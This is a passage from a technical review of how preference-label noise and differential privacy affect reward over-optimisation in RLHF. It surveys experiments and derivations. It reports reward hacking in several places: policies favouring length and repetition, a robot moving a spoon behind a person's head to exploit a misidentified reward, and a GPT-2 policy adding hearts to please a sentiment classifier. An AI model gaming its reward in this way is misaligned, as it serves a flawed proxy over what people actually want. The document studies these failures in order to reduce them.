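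The gap between proxy and gold reward is a poor measure of harm from flips, because shrinking the proxy's scores can narrow the gap even if gold reward falls. Disagreement between proxies trained on the same data is more informative. In the Cambridge and UCL experiments, the variance between the five proxies' scores started much higher with 25% flips than with clean labels. Smaller scores alone would have lowered this variance (halving the scores would quarter it), so the flips must have made the scores less reliable.

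The disagreement also grew during optimisation. When the team trained a policy with PPO on the average of the five noisy proxies, the variance rose by a factor of about 2.5, as the policy moved towards responses on which the proxies agreed less. With clean labels, the variance almost tripled. The noisy proxies were trained on the same wrong labels and may share errors, so disagreement measures only part of the total error.

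When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub for airlines. The team describe such responses as long and highly repetitive, and suggest that the reward model had learned to favour length regardless of content. In Wu's experiment, moderate label noise made reward scores depend more on length, so noise may make this kind of failure more likely.

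### Does a large noisy dataset act like a small clean one?

If flips only removed information, a large noisy dataset would produce the same results as a smaller clean one. By the earlier estimate for close pairs, 80,000 pairs with 25% of labels flipped should match 20,000 clean ones, and 46,000 should roughly match 10,000. Khalaf and colleagues used datasets that allow both comparisons, but they discuss the effects of noise and dataset size separately.

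Their results only broadly support the idea. Adding noise and removing data both made the decline more apparent, but the team describe the late rise in gold reward only for noisy labels, including with 80,000 pairs. They also suggest that a larger dataset may expose errors at small n, so that gold reward falls immediately. If the effect simply depended on sample size, we would expect the opposite, since more data should make the proxy more accurate.

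The estimate wrongly assumes that clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. In these experiments, a clean label always identifies the response with the higher gold reward, so it carries more information than a Bradley–Terry label. Flipping 25% of such labels is therefore equivalent to losing more than three quarters of the data, and 80,000 noisy pairs should be less informative than 20,000 clean ones.

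The number of prompts the pairs cover also matters. Khalaf and colleagues drew their pairs from responses to only 1,000 prompts, so their largest dataset had about 80 pairs per prompt. The Cambridge and UCL team had one pair for each of 46,000 prompts. Adding pairs for the same prompts helps average out flipped labels, but it gives the proxy no data on which responses people prefer for other prompts.

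Reward models trained on the two datasets can lead PPO to different policies even when the models rank responses equally well, because only the flipped labels shrink the scores. The two models are more likely to give similar results under best-of-n.

The estimate is still useful for judging when noise leaves too little data. With 25% flips, 10,000 pairs are equivalent to at most about 2,500 clean ones, which is close to the threshold of about 2,000 below which Gao and colleagues' proxies barely beat chance. With 35% flips, 46,000 pairs are equivalent to about 4,100 clean ones. The threshold may differ for other models, but a developer with a small dataset has little room for added noise.

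### When clean labels already fail

More data does not help if the training examples never separate what people want from something that usually accompanies it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated control tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. They compared pairs of recorded attempts using each task's true reward, trained a reward model on 52,326 of these comparisons, and then optimised a policy against it.

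| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success after optimising the learned reward | Success after optimising the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were accurate on the test pairs but gave high scores to behaviour that was rare or absent in the training data. In the recorded feeding attempts, the spoon usually approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The policy could then increase its reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head, where the difference is negative.

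The policy trained on the learned feeding reward scored 277 on that reward but −27 on the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 124 on the learned reward and 129 on the true one. The first policy did very well on the reward it was given, so poor optimisation does not explain its low true reward.

Tien and colleagues found that noise in the preferences can make such failures worse, as can irrelevant input features and missing information about the robot's state. A likely reason for the effect of noise is that only a few comparisons show that moving past the mouth is bad. Flipping some of those labels could remove the evidence against the wrong rule, while thousands of other comparisons would still support it. The same reasoning applies to rare flaws in text.

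The comparison of finished policies shows that the flip rate alone is not enough to predict over-optimisation. The same noise could affect two datasets very differently, depending on how many examples in each contradict the most likely mistake. Because each policy was compared after a million iterations of reinforcement learning, the results do not show where the true reward peaked.

### Finding the peak by measurement

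Since the peak depends on the training data and even on the random seed, a developer may do better to measure it for a particular reward model than to predict it from the flip rate. Khalaf and colleagues propose a way to do this called HedgeTune. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Sample responses from the starting policy and score each with the proxy and with a trusted judge, such as a larger reward model that is too expensive to use all the time.
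2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest.
3. Estimate r(u), the average gold reward of responses at each percentile.
4. Find the n that solves ∫ r(u)(1 + n log u)u^(n−1) du = 0, with the integral running from 0 to 1.

Best-of-n selects a response at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so the average gold reward is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1) over u. The expression in step 4 is the slope of this average as n changes, and the equation sets it to zero to find the peak.

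In the team's toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that the best response has a gold reward of 1. Gold reward rises with the proxy up to about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. A single random response has an average gold reward of 0.19. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, then drops to 0.32 by n = 80.

A developer can also keep n fixed and make the selection less strict. Soft best-of-n chooses each response with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune can find the λ that gives the highest gold reward. In experiments with trained proxies, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak as best-of-n, and gold reward then stayed almost flat as n increased. The best λ was zero when selecting by proxy reward lowered gold reward from the start.

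Measuring the peak requires gold scores for the responses that best-of-n is likely to select. At n = 1,000, half of the selected responses come from the top 0.07% of the starting policy's responses. A calibration sample of 1,000 responses would often contain none of these, and then it could not show whether the proxy overrates them.

Uniform random flips in the calibration labels do not change the chosen n, given enough labels. Suppose the trusted judge compares each response with a fixed reference, and r(u) is the response's probability of winning. If each judgement flips with probability p, the measured probability is p + (1 − 2p)r(u). The constant p adds nothing to the integral in step 4, and the factor 1 − 2p does not change where the integral is zero. A developer could therefore privatise the calibration labels by randomised response, although this would increase the number needed. A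 judge with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long responses, would still give the wrong n.

HedgeTune also relies on gold reward having a single peak. If gold reward falls and then rises, as in some of the runs with noisy labels, the slope is zero at the bottom of the dip, so the same equation gives the worst n instead of the best. A developer should check gold reward on both sides of the solution before using it.

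## Experiments and analysis of differentially private alignment

Developers can make preference data private by flipping labels, or by adding noise to the gradients during training, to a model that generates synthetic preference pairs, or to the reward scores when choosing a response. Noise in the labels, gradients or synthetic data makes the reward model a worse target for optimisation, whereas noise in the reward scores leaves the reward model unchanged and limits how hard anyone can optimise against it.

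### How noisy gradients differ from flipped labels

DP-SGD protects the whole record, which consists of the prompt, both responses and the label. Its gradient clipping and Gaussian noise affect reward margins differently than label flips do.

Clipping can stretch margins. Take a reward model that learns only a set of weights on fixed features of each response. The gradient for a pair has length (1 − P) × D, where P is the probability the model gives to the recorded label and D is the distance between the two responses' features. Suppose D = 1 and the clipping limit C is 0.25. Once the model favours the usual winner strongly, labels that agree with it produce short gradients, which clipping leaves alone. Labels that disagree produce long ones, which clipping cuts to 0.25. If one response wins a share Q of comparisons, training settles where

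Q(1 − P) = 0.25(1 − Q).

The table compares the resulting margins with those from label flips.

| Share of comparisons won | True margin | Fitted margin, 25% of labels flipped | Fitted margin, clipping at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.85 | 3.56 |

Clipping also reduces the influence of labels that contradict the model's current predictions. Some of those labels are mistakes, but others are the only evidence against a wrong rule the model has learned, like the few informative comparisons in Tien and colleagues' feeding task.

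A developer can avoid this distortion if the gradients have a known maximum length. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, point out that if feature vectors have length at most L, the gradients in this kind of reward model have length at most 2L. Clipping at C = 2L therefore leaves every gradient unchanged. Policy training has no such maximum, because its gradients depend on the gradient of log π, which can be arbitrarily large for improbable responses.

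Gaussian noise has an average of zero, so it doesn't pull the margins in either direction. If training runs long enough, the weights scatter around those that noiseless training would have found. The extra error makes the scores more spread out, whereas flips make them less so. In the earlier example with normally distributed gold reward (standard deviation v) and independent error (standard deviation s), the ideal policy at penalty β has a KL distance of

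(v² + s²) / (2β²).

When s = v, the policy moves twice as far as it would without error. Halving every margin would cut the distance to a quarter. If the KL penalty stays the same, gradient noise could therefore make over-optimisation appear sooner, while flips make it appear later.

The noise also affects some features more than others. DP-SGD adds noise of the same scale to every weight's gradient, and the data correct a weight only weakly if few comparisons depend on it. If the comparisons contain a tenth as much information about one feature as about another, ordinary sampling error has ten times the variance for the first feature, but error from gradient noise, averaged over a long run, can have a hundred times the variance. Heavy optimisation tends to find responses with unusual features, so a privately trained reward model could be over-optimised earlier than one trained on flipped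 labels with the same accuracy on ordinary pairs. None of the experiments below tests this prediction.

### Private training at every stage

In the first attempt at private RLHF, *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) used DP-SGD to add noise at every stage of training. They split their data into three parts that share no records, using the first for supervised fine-tuning, the second for the reward model and the third for PPO. If each person contributes to only one part, the final policy has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as each stage.

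The reward model had to be trained with differential privacy, as well as the PPO policy. DP-SGD's privacy calculation assumes that the gradients for a small batch depend only on the examples in that batch. A reward model trained without differential privacy would carry information from every preference pair into every batch and invalidate the calculation.

The team first trained three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to complete film reviews positively. The reward came from an existing sentiment classifier, so the noise affected only the language model. With GPT-2 Large, the average reward was 0.71 at ε = 1, 3.20 at ε = 4 and 3.32 without privacy, compared with −0.24 for the pretrained model. Because the same classifier was used for training and evaluation, these figures show how much optimisation the noise allowed, not whether the reviews improved.

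One of the private model's completions suggests that the policy may have learned to raise its reward by adding hearts, despite the noise. Given the opening "I am not a fan of Sean Penn", GPT-2 Large at ε = 4 added a heart symbol, called the film great, and finished with three more hearts. The classifier had learned from tweets, where hearts are a common sign of approval.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts. Wu and colleagues trained a private reward model on 179,000 human comparisons, optimised against it with private PPO, and scored the results with a reward model trained without privacy. The table shows how much PPO changed that score from its value after supervised fine-tuning.

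| Policy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.22 | +0.05 | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.90 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.09 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.21 | +1.06 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | +0.63 | +0.54 | +0.42 | +0.95 |

At ε = 1, all three policies were worse after PPO than before it. This looks like over-optimisation, but the team doesn't report the scores the private reward model gave, so there is no evidence that the proxy reward rose while quality fell. Noise in the PPO updates could have caused the decline by moving the policy in random directions, even with a perfect reward model.

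The last column overstates how much privacy reduces performance. The policies trained without privacy were optimised against the same reward model that scored them, so their scores are proxy rewards and could include over-optimisation. For the private policies, the scoring model was independent of the one used in optimisation, though it was trained on similar comparisons.

For GPT-2 Large, the gain also shrank as the privacy budget grew from 2 to 8. Less noise may have let PPO go further past a peak in gold reward, but the team tuned its settings imperfectly and says it would need more tuning to understand the pattern. All these results come from finished policies, with no gold reward reported at intermediate KL distances or training steps, so they can't show where any peak was.

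Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, also privatised every stage, but replaced plain gradient descent with private versions of Adam and AdamW, the optimisers that most developers use for language models. They tested GPT-2, Llama-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat at privacy budgets from 0 to 10 and without privacy. They scored the responses to 300 prompts with a separate public reward model, which is a better measure than a reward model that was also a training target.

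With private AdamW and PPO, Llama-8B scored 1.50 at ε = 1, 1.64 at ε = 2 and 1.85 at ε = 3, compared with 1.84 without privacy. Results with DPO followed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that privacy budgets of ε between 2 and 5 offer a good balance.

There are reasons to doubt those figures. The algorithm clips the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's gradient, so a single record can redirect the entire update. The paper's privacy analysis therefore requires a lot of noise. At ε = 3 over three passes through the data, the standard deviation in every parameter would be about seven times the clipping limit. It is hard to see how an 8-billion-parameter model trained with that much noise could match one trained without privacy. The description of the experiments mentions a different privacy calculation, which would permit less noise but assumes a different way of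 sampling batches.

The scores at ε = 0 are also strange. With a privacy budget of zero, the output cannot depend on the private data, yet Llama-8B scored higher there than at ε = 1 (1.56 against 1.50 with PPO). The team suggests that a small, noisy signal can be worse than none. Even if the scores are right, they were measured only at the end of training, so they don't show a turning point at any budget.

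### Privacy in the reward model alone

Cho and Sun add noise only when training the reward model, which they do with DP-SGD. This protects the full record, not just the label. They then use the reward model to reweight or select responses from a public language model, without using the preference data again.

Because of differential privacy's post-processing property, the guarantee for randomised labels also limits what any policy trained on them can reveal about the people who provided them. A developer can draw a million responses per prompt or remove the KL penalty without using more of the privacy budget. The reward model's errors also stay the same, and the policy can exploit them as fully as it could exploit an ordinary reward model's, so differential privacy doesn't limit over-optimisation.

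However, using private preference data to choose β or to check whether over-optimisation has started to reduce quality uses part of the privacy budget. So does running PPO on prompts from private conversations, which is why Wu and colleagues privatised that stage as well. Using public prompts and a public judge avoids both demands on the budget.

#### The price of privacy in the bound

Cho and Sun bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one, measured by gold reward minus β × KL distance. With M preference pairs, d features and DP-SGD at budget ε, the shortfall is at most on the order of

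d/(βM) + d/(βM²ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data. The second is the price of privacy, and it shrinks faster as data accumulate, whereas randomised response multiplies the effective amount of data needed by the same factor at any size. The proof assumes that true rewards are linear in the features and that the starting policy covers every policy under consideration.

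Privacy had a larger effect in the paper's synthetic experiments than the two terms imply when taken literally. With 1,000 pairs, seven features and β = 1, the average shortfall was about 0.043 at ε = 1 and 0.020 at ε = 2. If one part of the shortfall does not depend on ε and the other is proportional to 1/ε², privacy caused about 70% of the shortfall at ε = 1, and the two terms would be equal at about 2,500 pairs. On the literal reading, they are equal at M = 1/ε², which is one pair at ε = 1 and four at ε = 0.5, so privacy would have almost no effect in any realistic dataset.

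Much of the difference is in the constants. The privacy term is divided by λ, which measures how much information the comparisons contain about the feature they test least. When feature vectors have limited length, λ is at most proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of features, so 1/λ grows at least as fast as d. The crossover is then closer to d/ε² pairs than to 1/ε². For a reward model with about 2,000 weights at ε = 0.5, that is roughly 8,000 pairs instead of four.

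Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound that applies to every private method. It matches their upper bound in a range where privacy is the main source of error. That range requires M to be between d/ε and 1/ε², which is possible only if d is below 1/ε. With 2,000 weights, ε would have to be less than 0.0005.

#### Policies that fell below their starting point

The synthetic experiments come closer to measuring a turning point than the language-model tests because their true reward is known. Cho and Sun varied the KL penalty at ε = 1 and repeated each setting 30 times. The table gives the average change in gold reward minus β × KL distance, relative to the starting policy.

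| Preference pairs | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.070 | −0.096 | −0.135 |
| 500 | +0.012 | +0.035 | +0.096 |
| 1,000 | +0.032 | +0.064 | +0.116 |

With 100 pairs, weakening the penalty made the result worse, while with 1,000 pairs it made the result better. It would be natural to read the first row as over-optimisation, but the measure includes the KL penalty. In the example with normal gold reward and independent error, gold reward rises by v²/β and the penalty costs (v² + s²)/(2β), which leaves

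(v² − s²) / (2β).

When the error is larger than the true differences in quality (s > v), this is negative and becomes more negative as β falls, even though gold reward itself keeps rising. The first row of the table fits this pattern and over-optimisation equally well.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how noisy these reward models were. The best achievable gain would be v²/(2β), and a policy's shortfall, as a fraction of that gain, equals s²/v². At ε = 1, the estimated error variance is about twice the variance in true reward with 100 pairs and about 0.4 times with 1,000. With 1,000 pairs, the fraction stayed close to 0.4 at all three penalties, as the formula predicts.

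In a separate comparison, Cho and Sun held β at 1 and tried ε = 0.5, 1 and 2. They never varied the penalty and the privacy budget together, so the experiment can't show whether stronger privacy changes the best penalty. Plotting gold reward alone against KL distance would also have separated real declines in quality from drops caused by the penalty.

They compared their method, which uses a private reward model alone, with two that add noise to the policy. Private DPO fell below the starting policy in all 30 runs at β = 2, even with 1,000 pairs. Private RLHF, which used half the data for the reward model and half for a PPO-like update, fell below it in 47% of runs, compared with 7% for the private reward model alone. Raising the clipping limit made both alternatives worse, because DP-SGD's noise grows with the limit. A weak KL penalty lets the policy change a lot in response to a badly estimated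 reward, and at β = 0.5 with only 100 pairs, private DPO did better than the private reward model alone, with a shortfall of 0.176 against 0.323.

#### A private reward model for a language model

For a larger test, Cho and Sun used Google's Gemma-2B-IT and 40,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, 32,000 of them for training. They froze the language model and trained one layer of 2,049 parameters to produce the reward. On held-out pairs, the reward model matched the human label 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2.

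Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point over a fourfold change in the privacy budget. Cho and Sun attribute this to the frozen features, which limit what a single layer can learn however little noise there is. Clipping may also limit learning. They set the clipping threshold C to 1, which leaves gradients unchanged only if the difference between the feature vectors of paired responses has a length not much greater than 1, and a language model's final feature vectors can be much longer than that. Cho and Sun don't report the accuracy of the same layer trained without privacy, which would have shown how much the noise reduced accuracy.

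The private DPO and RLHF policies reached only 52–53% on the same pairs, but this is a weak comparison. Those policies updated 102,400 parameters, and at the same clipping limit and noise level, the noise vector for that many parameters is about seven times as long as for 2,049. The test also scored policies on whether they gave the preferred response a higher total probability, which depends on response length and is weak evidence of what they would write.

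The paper shows optimisation against the Gemma reward model for only one prompt, a request for a businessman's phone number. At ε = 1, best-of-2 and best-of-4 returned invented numbers, while best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 returned refusals. More sampling helped here, but one prompt up to n = 32 (about 2.5 nats) gives almost no evidence about where quality would peak.

### Private labels and synthetic pairs

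Randomised response is the usual mechanism when only the label needs protection. Cho and Sun name several alignment methods that use it, including *PROPS*, by Teku and colleagues (2025).

Label-flipping experiments also test randomised response. Of these, *Aligning to Illusions* comes closest to plotting gold reward against optimisation at several privacy budgets. It used swap rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, equivalent to ε of about 2.2, 1.4 and 0.85, but stopped at 3.2 nats without finding a decline in gold reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* went to 8.4 nats, with flip rates equivalent to ε of about 1.1 and 0.6, but most of its experiments used only clean labels or the lower flip rate.

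Randomised response protects less than DP-SGD and can harm the reward model more. At ε = 0.5, randomised labels on Cho and Sun's 32,000 training pairs would contain about as much information about close pairs as 1,900 clean labels, fewer than the number of weights in their reward model. However, randomised response works in the local model of differential privacy, whereas DP-SGD requires the developer to hold the original data.

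Another route is to train reward models on synthetic data. Wu and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tune a language model with DP-SGD on private text and then use it to generate new text. If a developer did this with preference pairs, they could train any number of reward models on the synthetic pairs without using more of the privacy budget, because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.

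Errors in private synthetic preference data could be harder to notice than flipped labels. A generator trained with differential privacy learns common patterns more easily than rare ones, so it might leave out the unusual comparisons that would have taught a reward model to reject bad responses that score highly. Every reward model trained on the synthetic pairs would have the same gap. The models might all give similar scores to a response that the data covers poorly, so disagreement between them would be a poor warning of over-optimisation.

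### Noise when selecting a response

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, leave the reward model unchanged and add noise to best-of-n. For each prompt, their method draws n responses, adds independent Gumbel noise with scale b to each score and returns the response with the highest noisy score. The Gumbel distribution is a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail.

Gumbel noise has a convenient property. Picking the highest noisy score is equivalent to choosing response i with probability

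e^(rᵢ/b) / Σ e^(rⱼ/b),

where r is the original score. Suppose that changing one record in the reward model's training data can change any score by at most Δ. The numerator then changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), and so does the denominator. Their ratio changes by at most e^(2Δ/b), so the choice is ε-differentially private with ε = 2Δ/b. At Δ = 0.1, noise of scale 0.2 gives ε = 1.

The guarantee covers only one response, so the privacy loss adds up over many, whereas a privately trained reward model can score any number without further loss. The guarantee also requires a value for Δ, which is as hard to bound for a neural network's scores as for its parameters.

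#### The KL penalty as a privacy mechanism

As n grows, noisy best-of-n approaches the ideal policy under a KL penalty of b. Drawing one response from an ideal KL-penalised policy is therefore differentially private already, with

ε = 2Δ/β.

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 in this formula raises ε from 0.2 to 2 when Δ = 0.1. More optimisation weakens privacy here because the reward model isn't private and each response reveals more about its scores. The guarantee doesn't cover the weights of a policy trained by PPO. That policy may be far from the ideal one, and its weights could reveal more than a single sampled response does.

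#### A bounded gap between proxy and gold reward

Selection noise also limits how far the chosen response can exploit the reward model. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation S under the starting policy, the selected response beats a random one on proxy reward with probability n/(n + 1) in ordinary best-of-n. This tends to 1. With noise of scale b, it levels off at

Φ(S / (b√2)),

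where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Jain and colleagues write this limit with the standard deviation of the reward error in place of S, which is the same only if all responses are equally good.

They also define a hacking gap, the average error in the selected response's score. With independent normal errors of standard deviation s, the gap under noisy selection approaches s²/b as n grows. Under ordinary best-of-n, the gap grows without limit, in proportion to √(log n), because the highest of n normal draws grows at that rate.

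A bounded gap doesn't mean better responses. Suppose gold reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1, and b = 1. The selected response then beats a random one on proxy reward at most 84% of the time, and the gap never exceeds 1. But gold reward also rises by at most 1, slightly less than the gain from ordinary best-of-10 with the same reward model. Errors of this kind never cause gold reward to fall, so the noise only reduces the gain from selection.

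Selection noise helps when high scores are misleading. In the earlier example, where 0.1% of responses are worthless but receive the highest score, adding noise of scale b = 0.03 makes average quality approach 0.94, the peak for ordinary best-of-n, and stay there as n grows. Over-optimisation still occurs if the noise is too small. At b = 0.001, average quality approaches only 0.50, so the turning point now depends on b rather than n.

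#### When privacy is free

Jain and colleagues bound the loss in gold reward relative to a target policy with coverage coefficient C. For normal errors and large n, the bound is on the order of

bC + s²/b + s√C.

The first term is the loss from choosing too randomly, and the second is the loss from over-optimisation. They balance at b = s/√C, where the bound is 3s√C. Huang and colleagues proved a limit which implies that no selection method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

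When ε is at least 2Δ√C/s, the noise scale required for privacy, b = 2Δ/ε, is no larger than s/√C. Jain and colleagues describe privacy as free when ε is above that threshold. In their example, with s = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the threshold is about 0.8.

Privacy has no drawback only if the developer keeps adding the best amount of noise. If the developer adds only as much noise as privacy requires, the noise shrinks as the privacy budget ε grows, and over-optimisation returns. With the example's numbers, the bound is about 1.5 at ε = 0.8, but 2.6 at both ε = 0.2, where selection is too random, and ε = 3.2, where it is too greedy. The team estimates that the bound also requires n to be above about 10,000 responses when the maximum reward is 5 and b = 1.

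Since the best b depends on C, which developers don't know, Jain and colleagues propose a second method that separates the amount of optimisation from the amount of privacy noise. It builds on Huang and colleagues' χ² rule:

1. Estimate the constant λ that makes the response weights add up correctly, and add Gaussian noise to it.
2. Draw fresh responses and add Gaussian noise to each score.
3. Accept each response in turn with a probability proportional to its noisy score minus λ, or zero if that is negative.
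4. Return the first accepted response, or a new random one if none is accepted.

The privacy loss depends on how many responses the method examines before it stops, not on the maximum number it may draw. Finding an acceptable response early therefore leaves more of the privacy budget for later prompts.

Jain and colleagues tested both methods with two language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, three sets of questions with known answers. Ordinary best-of-n got worse beyond a certain n, while the private methods did not. The second method matched or beat the first at the same level of privacy, and its advantage was largest when privacy was strong. These results support using selection noise to prevent a decline. But each reward model has the same errors at every ε, so the experiments can't show whether a reward model trained on noisier data would reach its turning point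 earlier.

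## Noise from real annotators

Randomised response and DP-SGD add a known amount of noise, but nobody knows how many labels human annotators get wrong, or which ones. The experimenters who flip 25% of labels to imitate human annotators base that figure on how often people disagree with one another, which is different from how often they are wrong.

### Disagreement between two people

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published noise rates for preference labels, meaning the share of labels that contradict the ground truth, such as an expert's preference. Depending on the dataset, the rates are 19–37% for people, 15–41% for AI judges and 21–37% for reward models.

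The human range comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a study of how people and language models judge chatbot answers. It defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a random question, so the 19–37% measures how often two people disagreed, not how often either was wrong. The human judges were mostly graduate students, although Gao, Alon and Metzler describe them as crowdworkers.

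Suppose two annotators each independently get 15% of pairs wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of pairs. They agree but are both wrong on another 2.25%. Anyone who mistook the 25.5% disagreement rate for the flip rate would conclude that labels on close pairs keep 24% of their information, when they actually keep 49%.

If two annotators make errors independently and at the same rate, a disagreement rate D implies an error rate of (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2. Disagreement rates of 19–37% then imply error rates of roughly 11–25%. But the same disagreement could come from one careful annotator and one careless one, and if both always favour the longer answer, they can agree every time even when the longer answer is worse.

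Disagreement rates also don't show which pairs the errors fall on. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. That rate fits equally well if each expert had a 17% chance of erring on any pair, or if 57% of the pairs were toss-ups and the experts never erred on the rest. With three votes per pair, the vote counts alone can't distinguish the two cases.

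The difference matters for judging reward models. The same paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on accuracy for any model trained on these labels. That is right in the toss-up case if the model is tested against a single expert's label. If the errors are spread evenly, a perfect model would match a single expert 83% of the time, so a model at 71.4% could still improve by about 12 percentage points.

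### Estimates for public datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. The paper uses these estimates to motivate a training method that leaves out suspect labels.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged as noisy |
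|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two high figures can't be rates of random error. If 47.8% of the labels in SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) were randomly wrong, no model could match more than about 52% of them, but Gao, Alon and Metzler list a reward model that disagreed with only 26.3% of the labels. Likewise, random errors on 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF would limit accuracy to 61%, but Wu's smaller reward model reached about 67%.

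For HH-RLHF, the likely reason is that Pan and colleagues scored responses one at a time. They counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs. Whether a response won depends partly on the response it was compared with, so the predictions of a model given only one of the two will contradict many correct labels.

The low figures don't prove that the labels are clean either. Cleanlab cannot flag an error that the model has learned to predict, so labels that consistently favour long answers would pass as clean. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the figures to justify using those three datasets as ground truth.

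### Raising the noise rate on purpose

To see what noise does to a finished policy, Gao, Alon and Metzler used DPO to train T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on summarising Reddit posts and on helpful dialogue. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the team corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels in one of three ways:

- flipping labels at random;
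- drawing each label with a probability that depended on the gold reward margin;
- adding normally distributed noise to each gold score before comparing the two.

The last two methods put most of the wrong labels on close pairs. The team then measured how often the gold model rated the trained policy's response above the starting policy's.

Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong, since the policy won more than half its comparisons, but at 50% the policy did worse than its starting point.

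At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise surprisingly did about equal harm, even though uniform flips destroy more information about clear pairs. But the three methods become more similar as the noise rate rises. To get 45% wrong labels on the summarisation task, the team had to divide the gold margins by 8, which makes the labels for nearly every pair close to random. At low rates, no method did much harm, so differences would be hard to detect.

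The standard preference model, Bradley–Terry, already contains some "noise". In the team's settings, labels drawn from it with the gold margins unchanged would contradict the gold model on about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the dialogue pairs.

These results don show where further optimisation starts to lower the win rate, because each policy has only one win rate, from the end of training. The noisy policies had probably not reached that point, though. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps a policy closer to its starting model, failed to reduce the harm from noise and sometimes made it worse, whereas it should have helped if the policies had passed their peak. That would fit the theory, since flipped labels shrink the margins that DPO fits and so already hold the policy back.

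### Swapped choices that most people missed

Simulating noise by flipping a gold model's labels assumes that annotators have settled preferences, which are sometimes recorded wrongly. Wu tested this assumption using choice blindness, a method from psychology. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of assistant replies from HH-RLHF. On some trials, a second page repeated the chosen reply and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, that page secretly showed the rejected reply instead, under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice.

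The fifty participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of them missed all four they were shown. One participant had chosen a reply about how the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer. The participant was then shown a different reply, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

AI raters, with some manual checking, sorted the explanations by which reply they described. In 21% of the trials people's reasons fitted the swapped reply, and in 35.5% their reasons were too vague to match to either reply. In 34.5% their reasons fitted the reply they had originally chosen, although they hadn't reported the swap.

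Some people will therefore defend a choice they never made, which suggests that many of these preferences were weak. But the 91% does not measure the error rate of ordinary labels, because participants had already chosen before the swap, and an annotation platform records that first choice. People who missed the swap had forgotten the text, not checked it or trusted the page, but they might still make the same choice if asked again. Wu also notes that professional platforms often keep both replies on screen, and leaves testing repeated judgements to future work.

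The same study's more useful finding about label noise is that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If 25% of those labels are wrong, as estimated earlier, and errors are independent, Wu's participants would have to err on about 38% of pairs to produce that figure.

In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten people judged 75 pairs of replies to their own questions, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases. Stable preferences with random slips on 20% of judgements would give this result. Differences in values between people can't explain the changed judgements, because the same person judged each pair both times.

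People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. This gap is what we would expect if noise were concentrated in close pairs, but there were so few pairs that it could be due to chance. The 74% rate also suggests that even strong preferences are not very consistent.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in ratings on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two similar requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

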